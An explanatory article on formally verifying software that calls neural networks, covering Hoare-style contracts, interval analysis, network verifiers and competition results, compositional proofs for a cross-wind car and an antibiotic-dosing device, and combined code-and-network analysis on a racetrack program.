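# Verifying software programs that call neural networks as subroutines

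## What does it mean to verify a program that calls a neural network?

Formal verification means proving that a program behaves as it should on every input it could receive, which is a stronger guarantee than testing it on many inputs and finding no errors. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces the idea to Alan Turing, who in 1949 proved a factorial routine correct by proving a small lemma for each instruction and then combining the lemmas. Program proofs still work in much the same way. But ordinary programs now often call a neural network, a function learned from examples rather than written step by step by a programmer. The program passes numbers to the network and acts on the numbers it returns, for example to keep a car on the road in a cross-wind or to find a record in a database.

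In one small program that calls a neural network, a vehicle moves over a grid. At each step, the network picks one of nine accelerations, which change the vehicle's speed by −1, 0 or +1 along each of two axes.

```
a  = network(x, y, vx, vy)  # index of the largest of nine scores
vx = vx + AX[a]             # AX = [-1,-1,-1, 0,0,0, 1,1,1]
vy = vy + AY[a]             # AY = [-1,0,1, -1,0,1, -1,0,1]
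x  = x + vx
y  = y + vy
assert x < 10               # there is a wall at x = 10
```

*Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks* (2021) tried out an analysis of code and network together on Racetrack, a similar navigation problem. The aim is to prove the assertion on the last line for every permitted starting position and speed. The restriction to permitted values is needed because a vehicle at x = 9 with a speed of 5 will hit the wall whatever the network picks. There is also an implicit second assertion that `a` is a whole number from 0 to 8, because the arrays have nine entries with those indices and the program goes wrong on any other value.

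### Triples and contracts

The standard notation for such claims is the Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}. P and Q are conditions on the program's variables and C is a piece of code. The triple means that if P, the precondition, holds before C runs, and C finishes, then Q, the postcondition, holds afterwards. For instance:

{x ≤ 6 and vx ≤ 3} `x = x + vx` {x ≤ 9}

If P is false, the triple gives no guarantee about the result. If {P} C₁ {R} and {R} C₂ {Q} both hold, then {P} C₁; C₂ {Q} holds too. This rule formalizes Turing's idea of combining separate checks into a proof of the whole program.

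When C is a procedure that other code calls, P and Q together form its contract. The caller must ensure that P holds before the call and may then rely on Q after it. To verify the procedure itself, one assumes P and proves Q. Neither proof depends on the internals of the other component. Assume-guarantee reasoning means proving each part on the assumption that the others satisfy their contracts, then combining the proofs.

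Tony Hoare published the triples in 1969. In the early 1980s Cliff Jones, and separately Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy, worked out how to reason in this way about components that run side by side. Later that decade Bertrand Meyer built contracts into the programming language Eiffel under the name "design by contract". Reasoning about components that run side by side can become circular, because A may be correct only if B is, and B only if A is, which also holds when both are broken. The usual solution is induction over time, where each component must meet its guarantee for one step longer than the others have met theirs. A single network call doesn't create this problem, since the network never calls the program back. The circularity returns when the network's output at one step helps determine its input at the next, as it does for the vehicle.

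An analysis is sound if it never reports that an unsafe program is safe. A sound analysis may still raise false alarms, and one that returns "don't know" for every program is sound but useless. The hard part is building a sound analysis that can still prove some programs safe.

### A network has no specification to read off

You can usually work out much of an ordinary procedure's contract by reading its code, because the loops and variable names show some of what the programmer intended. In the lecture slides *Abstract Interpretation*, Urban (2025) writes out a tiny neural network as ordinary code. One line multiplies the first input by −0.31, adds 0.99 times the second, and subtracts 0.63. A later line replaces the result with 0 if it is negative, and the rest is similar. These lines are simple enough to execute by hand, but a reader can't work out from them what the network is for.

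Albarghouthi thinks that, for most learned tasks, it is unrealistic for the contract to require the right answer. To prove that a factorial routine is correct, we compare it with the mathematical definition of a factorial, but there is no mathematical definition of a picture of a cat, which is why people train a network to recognize cats.

People can write down particular things that the network must or must not do. The oldest benchmark in the field is ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise an aircraft on how to avoid a collision. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives one of its properties, which is that if an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network must not output "clear of conflict". This requirement came from the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software, and they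 could not have found it in the network's weights.

### Nine entries, two questions

In the vehicle example, a program analyser (a tool that proves properties of conventional code) typically cannot see inside `network`. The safe course is to havoc the call, which means treating it as if it could return any value of its type. If `a` is a 32-bit integer, it has 4,294,967,296 possible values, of which only nine are valid indexes. The analyser therefore cannot prove that `AX[a]` stays within the array, and it will report −1 or 9 as a possible failure. This warning is a false alarm, though it is justified because the analyser has no information about the network's outputs.

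Now add a contract with no precondition and the postcondition 0 ≤ a ≤ 8. The analyser assumes it after the call and the proof goes through at once. The contract is trivial in the sense that it has nothing to do with training. The network produces nine scores, the code takes the position of the largest, and that position lies between 0 and 8 whatever the weights happen to be. A network full of random numbers would satisfy it too. (Even so, somebody should look at the code that picks the largest score. A loop that starts with index −1 and replaces it whenever it meets a larger score will return −1 if every score is "not a number", the special value that floating-point arithmetic gives for things like zero divided by zero.)

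The assertion about the wall is another matter. Suppose the vehicle is at x = 7 with vx = 2. The trivial contract allows a = 8, which raises vx to 3 and puts the vehicle at x = 10, in the wall. To rule this out the proof needs a contract about the choice itself:

if x = 7 and vx = 2, then a ≤ 5

Indexes 0 to 5 do not increase vx, so if the network always returns one of them, x is at most 9 and the assertion holds. This requires the largest of the nine scores to be among the first six for every y and vy in the permitted range, which depends on the weights the network has learned. A type declaration cannot establish this, so someone has to analyse the network.

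This contract may also not be the right one. With a = 5, the vehicle passes the assertion and reaches x = 9 at speed 2. Even the hardest braking then only slows it to 1, and it hits the wall one step later. Proving that the vehicle never crashes, over any number of steps, requires a ≤ 2 at x = 7, so that the vehicle starts braking immediately. There may be no contract that is strong enough for the program's proof and that the network can also satisfy.

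### Computing with intervals

One common way to prove something about infinitely many inputs is abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. The analyser runs the program on descriptions of sets of values instead of single values. The kind of description it uses is called its abstract domain, and intervals are the simplest useful one.

Suppose vx is anywhere in [0, 2] and x is anywhere in [0, 6] before the two lines that update them run. Assume only the trivial contract, so `AX[a]` lies in [−1, 1].

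- `vx = vx + AX[a]` gives vx in [0 − 1, 2 + 1] = [−1, 3].
- `x = x + vx` gives x in [0 − 1, 6 + 3] = [−1, 9].

Every possible run ends inside these intervals, so x < 10 holds for all of them. The program is therefore safe for one step if it starts far enough from the wall, whatever the network has learned. If x starts in [0, 7] instead, the last interval becomes [−1, 10], and the analyser can no longer prove the assertion.

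The same arithmetic works inside a network, which is a sequence of many simple steps. Albarghouthi's smallest example is a single neuron that computes max(0, 2x + 1). The function max(0, z) is called ReLU, for rectified linear unit, and it leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If x lies in [−1, 1], then 2x + 1 lies in [−1, 3], and after the ReLU the result lies in [0, 3].

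Interval arithmetic loses precision because it doesn't track how values depend on one another. Suppose one neuron computes max(0, x), another computes max(0, −x), and the network adds them. For x in [−1, 1], the sum is |x|, so it never exceeds 1. Interval arithmetic puts each neuron in [0, 1] and the sum in [0, 2], even though the two neurons are never both positive. A contract requiring the sum to be at most 1.5 would hold, but the analysis would fail to prove it. Splitting the input interval at 0 fixes this. On [−1, 0], the first neuron is exactly 0, so the sum lies in [0, 1]. The same bound holds on [0, 1], where the second neuron is exactly 0. This proves the contract for every x in [−1, 1].

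### What network verifiers can do now

A network verifier is a tool that proves properties of this kind about a given trained network. It takes in the network, usually in a file format called ONNX, together with a precondition P on the inputs and a postcondition Q on the outputs. Cordeiro and colleagues state the problem as deciding whether P(x) implies Q(f(x)) for every x, where f is the network. In practice the tool hunts for an x that satisfies P and breaks Q. There are three ways for this to end:

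- It shows that no such x exists, and the contract is proved.
- It finds one and returns it as a counterexample, which the user can feed to the network to see the failure.
- It runs out of time or precision, and the answer is "unknown".

For the vehicle, the tool would fix x = 7 and vx = 2, let y and vy range over their intervals, and look for a case where one of the last three scores is the largest. Because the tool works with real numbers, it might return y = 3.4, which is not a position on the grid. The contract as written would then be false for the network, but the program might still be safe.

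*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. It adds that verifiers for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete, which means they return "unknown" for some true properties. The growth comes from the ReLU neurons, each of which is either on or off. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 of them, which makes 2³⁰⁰ combinations. The strongest tools use branch and bound, which pushes linear bounds through the layers and splits into cases only where the bounds are too loose. Linear bounds keep more of the dependence between values than intervals do.

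Researchers compare their tools every year at VNN-COMP, a competition that began in 2020. The organisers run every entry on machines of equal cost, award 10 points for a correct verdict and deduct 150 for a wrong one. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its makers produced in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108. A deliberately minimal entry, which searches for a counterexample and then tries bounds without splitting, found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs, so most of the difficulty evidently lies in the proofs.

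α,β-CROWN had also come first a year earlier, solving 2,575 problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The two totals are not directly comparable, because the main track grew from 16 sets of problems to 24. The growth is still informative, because a set enters the main track only if at least half of the participants vote for it. Small vision transformers and a 138-million-parameter image classifier both moved up from the secondary track in 2026.

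| Networks in the 2026 main track | Parameters | Inputs | What a property covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | Random ring-shaped regions of states |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The whole bounded state space |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Ranges of the five measurements |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | One image, each value changed by up to 1/255 |
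| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | One image, with between one pixel and all of them changed |

The table's last column matters more than its second. Tools can verify the big networks when the property concerns only inputs close to a single image. A program's contract usually has to cover every input the code might pass, and the table's networks for that kind of property are small. The tools can fail even on inputs close to a single image. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. With 1,000 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN still timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 problems, including 14% of those for one of the networks.

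Large language models are well beyond this. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, and that a verifier that can only query the model must try them all in the worst case. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), which makes about 4 × 10³⁷ texts of just eight tokens. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does check GPT-2's choice of next token in tiny neighbourhoods of given inputs, and certifies 40% of its samples at a radius of 0.002. However, the method relies on a safety multiplier of 2, and that value is supported by 450 test cases in which no wrong certificate turned up, which is good evidence but not a proof.

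Verifiers are programs too, so they have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result from α,β-CROWN, 94 from the fourth-placed NeuralSAT, and 955 from a newcomer, Agate, whose author attributes part of the problem to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. A corrupted counterexample does little harm, since running the network on it exposes the mistake. A false "proved" verdict is much worse, because no single run will reveal it. The organisers would eventually like every "proved" verdict to come with a proof that a separate program can check.

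None of these tools takes the calling program as input. The people who propose problems sometimes build the surrounding code into the network. For example, the safety certificates in the table include the control policy and the physics of the system as extra layers. This does not always work. Kaulen and colleagues describe a database index in which the output of one network determines which network to call next. Verifiers could not handle that choice, so the proposers trained a single larger network to replace the networks and the choice between them, and the tools verified that instead.

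## How does a contract split the proof between the code and the network?

Instead of folding the program into the network, one can keep the two apart, write a contract for the network, and prove two separate theorems. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, write the whole system as W(S(N)). N is the network, S is the conventional software that calls it, and W is a model of the world in which the software acts, such as a road with wind blowing across it. Φ is the safety property they want for the whole system, for example that a car never leaves the road, and ψ is the network's contract. The two theorems are:

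- The network theorem: ψ(N). The trained network satisfies the contract.
- The system theorem: for every function f, if ψ(f) then Φ(W(S(f))). The system is safe with any function in the network's place, as long as that function satisfies the contract.

Since N is one of the functions f, the two together give Φ(W(S(N))).

The system theorem covers every function that satisfies ψ, so its proof cannot use the network's layers, weights or training data. The theorem would hold equally if f were a lookup table or a one-line formula. If engineers retrain the network, they have to prove ψ again for the new one, which can take a verifier hours or days, but they don't have to redo the system proof. The drawback is that the proof can't use any other property of the network. Even if the network is far more accurate than its contract requires, the system theorem's guarantee is no stronger.

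Splitting the proof also lets each half use the tool that suits it. In an interactive theorem prover, a person builds a proof and the computer checks every step. Such provers are well suited to reasoning about loops, physics and unlimited time, but they work poorly on networks. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) report in *Vehicle* that the largest network anyone had verified purely inside one had a few hundred neurons.

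### A car in a cross-wind

The standard small example goes back to a 1990 paper by Robert Boyer, Milton Green and J Moore, who proved that a conventional controller keeps a car on a straight road in a cross-wind. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) replaced the controller with a neural network and made the sensor unreliable. Only the car's sideways position matters, with the centre of the road at 0 and the edges at −3 and 3. At each time step the network `c` receives the current and previous sensor readings and returns a change in the car's sideways velocity.

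```
# all variables start at 0; repeat forever:
wind     = wind + shift                 # shift is between -1 and 1
position = position + velocity + wind
previous = reading
reading  = position + error             # error is between -0.25 and 0.25
velocity = velocity + c(reading, previous)
assert -3 <= position <= 3
```

The wind can change by at most 1 in each step, but its speed has no limit, so after 100 steps it could be blowing at 100 units per step. The model doesn't limit the car's velocity either, so the car can always steer hard enough to compensate. These assumptions become physically unrealistic after many steps, but they keep the algebra short.

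If we havoc the call to `c`, the proof fails at the second position. The first position equals the first wind shift, so it lies between −1 and 1, but the second depends on whatever `c` returned, which could be a million. We therefore need a contract, and in this case we can calculate it.

### Deriving the contract

Let p be the car's current position and q its previous one. Just before the network's call, p = q + velocity + wind, so velocity + wind = p − q, which is simply the distance that the car has just moved. The network then adds c(x, y) to the velocity, where x is the current reading and y is the previous one. At the start of the next step, the wind changes by some shift. So:

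next position = p + (p − q) + c(x, y) + shift = c(x, y) + 2p − q + shift

The network doesn't know p and q. It has only the readings, where x = p + current error and y = q + previous error. Replacing p and q gives:

next position = [c(x, y) + 2x − y] + shift − 2(current error) + (previous error)

Velocity and wind have both dropped out, so it doesn't matter how large they become.

In the bracket, 2x − y equals x + (x − y), which is where the car would end up, according to the readings, if it repeated its last move. Adding c(x, y) gives the forecast after steering. The remaining terms are the possible errors in this forecast. The current sensor error counts double because the forecast uses the current reading twice, once for where the car is and once for how fast it is drifting.

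At worst, the wind shift adds 1, the current error adds 0.5 and the previous error adds 0.25, which makes 1.75. The road extends 3 units from the centre, which leaves 1.25 for the bracket. The contract is therefore:

if |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25, then |c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

A car on the road can't produce a reading beyond 3.25, because the edge is at 3 and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25. The network may return anything for readings beyond that limit.

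The contract is easy to satisfy. The formula c(x, y) = y − 2x makes the bracket 0, so the network only has to learn this formula to within 1.25. Daggitt and colleagues' 2022 paper uses a network of more than 20,000 nodes, which they admit is "complete overkill". They wanted to show that the method works with a network too big for a theorem prover, and they kept the driving task simple because a harder one would have taken more space to explain.

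### Why the argument is not circular

The network's outputs influence its later inputs, so the proof about the car looks circular. The contract applies only while the car is on the road, and the car stays on the road only if the network satisfies the contract.

Induction over time breaks the circle. The trick is to find a condition on the car's state that is true at the start and that each step preserves, which is called an inductive invariant. For the car, this one works:

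- |position| ≤ 3
- |reading − position| ≤ 0.25
- |position + velocity + wind| < 2

The last line limits where the car will be after the next step if the wind doesn't change. At the start every variable is 0, so all three conditions hold. Suppose they hold at the end of some step. The next position is position + velocity + wind + shift, so its size is less than 2 + 1 = 3 and the car is still on the road. The new reading is off by at most 0.25, so it is within 3.25, as the old reading was. The contract's precondition therefore holds when the program calls the network, and we can use the postcondition, which limits the bracket to 1.25. The two sensor errors add at most 0.75, so the size of the new position + velocity + wind is again less than 2, and all three conditions still hold.

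Each call's precondition depends only on what happened before that call, so the proof is not circular. The proof also doesn't depend on how many steps have passed, so the car's safety guarantee holds for any number of steps.

The proof has no slack, since 1.25 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 is exactly 3. The following run shows how close the car can come to the edge when the network satisfies its contract. The wind rises by 1 at every step, and the sensor errs first one way and then the other.

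| Step | Wind | Position | Sensor error | Reading | Network returns | Bracket | New velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | +0.25 | 1.25 | −2.50 | 0.00 | −2.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.25 | +1.99 | 1.24 | −0.51 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.99 | | | | | |

If the network had returned 2.02 at step 2 instead of 1.99, the bracket would have been 1.27 and the car would have ended up at 3.02, off the road. So a network that misses its contract by 0.02 can cause an accident, but only with the worst possible wind and sensor errors.

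The contract also depends on the hardware. For a road of half-width H, a maximum wind shift of W and a maximum sensor error of E, the same derivation limits the size of the bracket to H − W − 3E. Doubling the maximum sensor error to 0.5 would cut the network's allowance from 1.25 to 0.5. At an error of about 0.67, the allowance would be zero and no network could satisfy a contract of this form.

This contract guarantees only that the car stays on the road. Imandra, a company that makes a theorem prover of the same name, has published a proof for Boyer, Green and Moore's original car, which uses whole-number units and has a perfect sensor. The invariant in that proof is a list of 13 "good" combinations of position and wind plus velocity. The proof shows that the car never strays more than 3 units from the centre line, and that it returns to the line and stays there if the wind holds steady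 for at least four steps. The network's contract doesn't guarantee this return. With a steady wind and a perfect sensor, the next position equals the bracket, so a network that always leaves the bracket at 1.2 will keep the car 1.2 units off-centre forever. To guarantee that the car returns to the centre, we would have to write a stronger contract, which the network might not satisfy.

### Checking both halves by machine

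Daggitt and colleagues first proved the car theorem in the prover Agda. Their 2026 paper repeats the result in Rocq (formerly called Coq), Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. In each case the user writes the contract once, in a small language called Vehicle, which translates it for both the prover and the network verifier Marabou.

For its half of the proof, Marabou runs two searches over all pairs of readings within range, one for a pair that makes the bracket 1.25 or more and one for a pair that makes it −1.25 or less. Daggitt and colleagues chose Marabou in 2022 partly because the contract limits a combination of the network's output and its inputs, and interval-based verifiers could at the time handle only limits on the output alone.

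The prover never receives the network. In Agda, Rocq and Imandra, the generated file declares a function `controller` with no definition and adds an axiom that it satisfies ψ. The prover accepts ψ without proof, but Marabou has already checked it. If no function could satisfy the axiom, it would introduce a contradiction, from which the prover could prove any theorem. The car's contract avoids this problem because y − 2x satisfies it. Isabelle/HOL has a tidier mechanism called a locale, which makes ψ an assumption of the theorems proved inside it instead of a global axiom. The user then gets the system theorem itself, including its "for every function f".

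In Agda and Rocq, the proof fails if someone retrains the network and forgets to verify it again. Vehicle stores a fingerprint of the network's file along with Marabou's verdict. When the prover checks the proof, Vehicle compares the fingerprint with the current file and rejects the proof if the file has changed. The Isabelle/HOL and Imandra versions don't have this check yet, so there the proof would still pass with the old verdict.

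All four proofs also depend on Marabou and Vehicle being free of relevant bugs. The guarantee is therefore weaker than people usually expect from a theorem prover, where users should need to trust only a small core. Imandra already has a checker for the proofs that Marabou outputs, which would reduce this dependence, but Daggitt and colleagues leave connecting it to Vehicle for future work.

### Doses of an antibiotic

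Daggitt and colleagues call the car example a toy in their 2025 paper. The more serious test, in the 2026 paper, is a device that gives a patient repeated doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. The network takes the drug's current concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and returns the next dose. The safety property is that the concentration never exceeds a limit, even between doses, however many doses are given. The device is harder to verify than the car, which moves in discrete steps, because the concentration keeps changing between calls to the network.

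A single dose D raises the concentration after time t by

C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

where V is the volume of blood and kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. The curve rises to a single peak, at time ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ), and then falls. The contract requires that

current concentration + peak of the new dose ≤ limit

This is enough if the device always waits at least until the last dose has peaked before it gives another. The level of drug already in the blood is then falling, so after the new dose the old drug contributes at most what it did at the moment of dosing, and the new drug adds at most its peak. The contract guarantees that the sum is within the limit. The concentration is therefore also within the limit when the next dose is due, so the induction can continue.

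The generated Rocq file sets kₐ = 4.5, kₑ = 3.5, V = 10 and a concentration limit of 30. With these values, a dose peaks after about 0.25 units of time, and each unit of drug adds about 0.0415 to the concentration at its peak. If the patient's concentration is 20, it can rise by 10, so the network may return at most about 240. The contract is cautious because the existing concentration will have fallen somewhat by the time the new dose peaks, but this has little downside here.

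The proof of the system theorem takes about 1,200 lines of Rocq and relies heavily on existing libraries for derivatives, limits and exponentials. Agda has none of these, and its standard library doesn't even have the real numbers, so being able to write the contract once and then pick a prover is useful. The network is small, with hidden layers of 128 and 64 nodes. Daggitt and colleagues used the contract to train the network as well as to verify it afterwards. They recommend training with the contract in general, because a network trained only on data is unlikely to satisfy it.

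If the concentration is exactly at the limit, the contract permits no dose. Marabou has difficulties with strict inequalities, so the generated file contains an adapted version of the contract. For concentrations up to 99% of the limit, the network must satisfy the formula. In the last 1%, its dose must only be less than 0.001. Such a dose could raise the concentration by about 0.00004, which is medically irrelevant, but the adapted condition is not quite the one that the theorem on paper assumes.

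The theorem is about a model that treats the body as a single pool of blood, and the data behind the network are simulated. If a patient's kidneys fail between doses, kₑ changes, and the proof doesn't apply to that patient until someone measures the new value.

### Finding a contract that is strong enough

With the car, algebra produced the contract for us. Usually someone has to invent ψ, and Daggitt and colleagues expect this to take deep expertise in the problem at hand. It is tempting to skip this and write down a list of things that any sensible network would do. Consider this one for the car:

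if both readings are greater than 2, then c(x, y) < 0

A good controller steers back when the car is far to one side, and a verifier could check that a network does this, but this property isn't enough to keep the car on the road. Suppose the car has just moved from 2.1 to 2.8, the sensor is perfect and the wind is steady. A network that returns −0.01 satisfies the property, but the car's next position is 2 × 2.8 − 2.1 − 0.01 = 3.49, which is off the road.

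In 2017 Reluplex, one of the first network verifiers, proved several properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Daggitt and colleagues describe some of them, for instance that the network reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far away, under various conditions on angle and speed. Each property concerns a single call to the network, not a whole encounter, in which the network's advice changes the aircraft's course and the new course changes the network's next input.

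In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) studied the whole loop by working backwards through a rounded version of the aircraft's possible states, and found that the system is unsafe. This doesn't contradict Reluplex, but it means that no list of true properties of these networks could have served as ψ for the encounters Bak and Tran modelled. If the networks satisfy ψ and the system is still unsafe, then the system theorem for ψ is false.

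A better way to get a contract is to start from a conventional controller that somebody has already proved safe. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, do this with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix computer programs with continuous motion. Their starting point is a control envelope, which describes all the actions that a controller may take in each situation without fixing which one it takes. Their running example is a car that follows another car. The envelope always allows full braking, and it allows other accelerations only under conditions that ensure the car can still avoid a crash. KeYmaera X proves that any controller that stays inside the envelope is safe for unlimited time. An existing method, ModelPlex, then turns the envelope into a formula that relates the car's state to the accelerations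 allowed in that state. The contract is:

if the state satisfies the envelope's invariant, then the network's action satisfies the formula

They prove once and for all that if a sound verifier finds no violation of this contract, the system containing the network is safe. Engineers can then derive ψ from the envelope almost mechanically. The creative work shifts to designing the envelope, where they can draw on decades of control theory.

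The resulting contracts can be hard for verifiers to handle. Most verifiers accept only linear conditions, but a contract may involve, for example, stopping distance, which grows with the square of speed. The logic can also be complicated. In an aircraft example, the obvious way of splitting the contract into simple queries could have produced up to 39 trillion queries. Teuber and colleagues wrote a tool that needed about 19,000.

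That example was a set of networks for vertical collision avoidance, which advise the pilot to climb or descend (ACAS Xu advises on turns). Teuber and colleagues took an envelope that other researchers had proved safe and considered intruders in level flight. There are eight cases, one for each piece of advice the pilot might have just received. The networks were safe in two, after "do not climb" and "do not descend". In the other six, the tool found between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of inputs with unsafe advice. In one encounter, the network's advice changes from climb to descend, which leads to a near mid-air collision six seconds later.

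That concrete encounter is important because breaking the contract does not prove that the system is unsafe. The contract is sufficient for safety, but it may be stricter than necessary. To show that a system is unsafe, one has to trace the violation through the system to a crash.

Testing may not reveal such failures. Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer a Zeppelin in gusty wind. It performed very well on average, and they learned only from the verification that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space, because it couldn't cope with unlikely gusts.

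Daggitt and colleagues, who now include Teuber, point out that in the earlier work people joined the system theorem and the network theorem with pen and paper. KeYmaera X checked the first and a separate tool checked the second, but no program confirmed that ψ was the same in both. If someone swapped a pair of inputs or wrote a wrong sign, both tools could still report success. Vehicle closes most of this gap by generating both versions of ψ from one text. However, it has so far relied on Marabou, which accepts only linear contracts. The dosing example therefore replaced the exponentials with fixed numbers slightly above or below their true values, and Rocq then proved that the true values lie in between. Connecting Vehicle to a verifier for nonlinear contracts remains future work.

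### Cheaper proofs for the conventional half

Until recently, the human labour needed to prove the system theorem was reason enough not to attempt this kind of verification. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. AI has since reduced that labour. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an engineer at Galois, a company that specialises in formal methods, reports that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps by itself but still needed a human to manage the proof as a whole. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* goes further and argues that AI can automate the most difficult and time-consuming parts of formal verification. Its evidence comes from mathematics, where AI-assisted systems have helped solve long-standing problems posed by Paul Erdős and have translated Fields Medal-winning proofs into the language of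 the theorem prover Lean, filling in gaps automatically.

A theorem prover checks every step the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it, so AI-written proofs of the system theorem need no special trust. People still have to read the theorem's statement, because a prover will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. AI-written proofs don't make the network theorem easier to prove, because the difficulty there is the verifier's search through the network's neurons. But when the system theorem is easier to prove, it becomes practical to try several contracts for the same program until one is both strong enough for the program and true of the network.

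## Can the code and the network be analysed together, without a written contract?

Writing a contract takes expertise, and a contract strong enough for the program may be false for the network. One way to avoid both problems is to analyse the code and the network together, without a written contract. When a program analyser reaches a network call, it can run a network analysis on only the inputs possible at that point, then use the resulting range of outputs to analyse the rest of the code. Maria Christakis and colleagues call this method neuro-aware program analysis. In *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks*, they present their tool as the first to combine the two kinds of analysis in this way.

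The analyses of the code and the network have to alternate. In a loop like the one in the grid program with the nine accelerations, each analysis needs the other's result at every pass, so neither can finish on its own.

### One call, step by step

A program analyser has a rule for each kind of statement, called a transfer function. It turns a description of the possible states before the statement into a description of the possible states after it. For a network call o := nn(i₁, …, iₙ) and a description d, the transfer function is

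forget(d, o) ⊓ convert⁻¹( N( convert( project(d, i₁, …, iₙ) ) ) )

where N is the network analysis and ⊓ means that both descriptions hold. In the grid program, suppose the analyser knows that x is 5 or 6, vx is 2, y is 4, vy is 0 and the step counter is 3. The variable `a` still holds 8 from the previous step.

1. **Project.** Keep the facts about x, y, vx and vy, which are the network's inputs.
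2. **Convert.** Translate them into the network analysis's own domain. Here whole numbers become ranges of normalised floating-point numbers.
3. **Run the network analysis.** It computes a range for each of the nine scores. An acceleration remains possible unless some other one is certain to score higher.
4. **Convert back.** Turn the remaining accelerations into a fact about `a` that the program analyser can use, say a ≤ 5.
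5. **Forget.** Remove a = 8 from the original description, because the call overwrites it.
6. **Intersect.** Combine the two. The analyser still knows x, vx and the counter, and it now also knows that a ≤ 5.

With steps 1 to 4 left out, only forget(d, o) remains, which is the same as havocking the call.

The rule is sound because the conversions may add possible values but never remove any, and the network analysis covers every output the network can produce. The true value of `a` is therefore always in the intersection. Any network analysis that covers every possible output would work. Christakis and colleagues tried two existing tools, DeepSymbol and Eran, originally built to check that small changes to an input, such as an image, don't change a network's answer. They analysed the program with Crab, which works on compiled C code.

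The conversions can still make a proof fail by losing precision. Christakis and colleagues give the example of a network that picks one of eight moves, numbered 0 to 7. Suppose the network analysis narrows the choice to moves 1 and 7. If the program analyser works with intervals, its closest description is [1, 7], which also includes the five moves in between. In the grid program, suppose there is an obstacle straight ahead and the network always swerves, with a = 3 or a = 5. The interval [3, 5] also contains 4, which would leave the velocity unchanged and send the vehicle into the obstacle. Such losses of precision made the proofs fail in the experiment described below, so Christakis and colleagues switched to a domain called Boxes, which can express "1 or 7".

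The program also reads arrays to look up obstacles in a stored map. An analyser commonly describes a whole array with one or a few ranges, so a free cell could look like an obstacle. As with network calls, a separate analysis handles each array read. It lists the possible indexes and looks up every one. For example, if the array is 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and the index is between 0 and 6, this shows that the element is at most 8. A single range for the whole array would be [0, 13], which is too wide to prove that the element is less than 13. This method works only because the program never changes these arrays after setting them up.

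### Racetrack

The test program steers a vehicle over a map to a goal. It has about 400 lines of C and calls a network with 14 inputs, 9 outputs and 64 neurons in each hidden layer. The inputs describe the vehicle's position, velocity and distance from goals and obstacles. The loop runs for at most 50 steps and ends early if the vehicle crashes or arrives. The analyser tries to prove that the vehicle reaches the goal and, if this fails, that it doesn't crash.

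Christakis and colleagues analysed each start cell separately. If the program were fully predictable, running it for 50 steps would be enough to see what happens, so they added noise. At each step, the program may ignore the network and leave the velocity unchanged, except when the vehicle is close to an obstacle. One start cell can then lead to as many as 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) different runs, too many to try one by one.

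The program had 26 variants, with different maps, networks and kinds of noise. (The project's web page, *Safety Verification*, gives the number as 33.) For comparison, Christakis and colleagues ran Crab alone with the call havocked. Even with its most precise domains, it couldn't prove any start cell safe, because a vehicle that may accelerate in any direction at any time can always hit something. The combined analysis did far better on the same programs.

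| Map | Noise | Start cells proved to reach the goal (DeepSymbol / Eran) | Minutes per start cell | Share of time on the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Network ignored at times | 216 / 214 | 14.9 / 8.2 | 30% / 38% |
| Large | Network ignored at times | 455 / 459 | 18.9 / 16.7 | 16% / 57% |
| Ring | Network ignored at times | 499 / 485 | 11.6 / 18.3 | 27% / 54% |
| Small | Network's choice uncertain | 170 / 181 | 15.7 / 8.4 | 37% / 45% |
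| Large | Network's choice uncertain | 109 / 131 | 13.4 / 14.2 | 21% / 65% |
| Ring | Network's choice uncertain | 195 / 203 | 8.0 / 13.2 | 26% / 54% |

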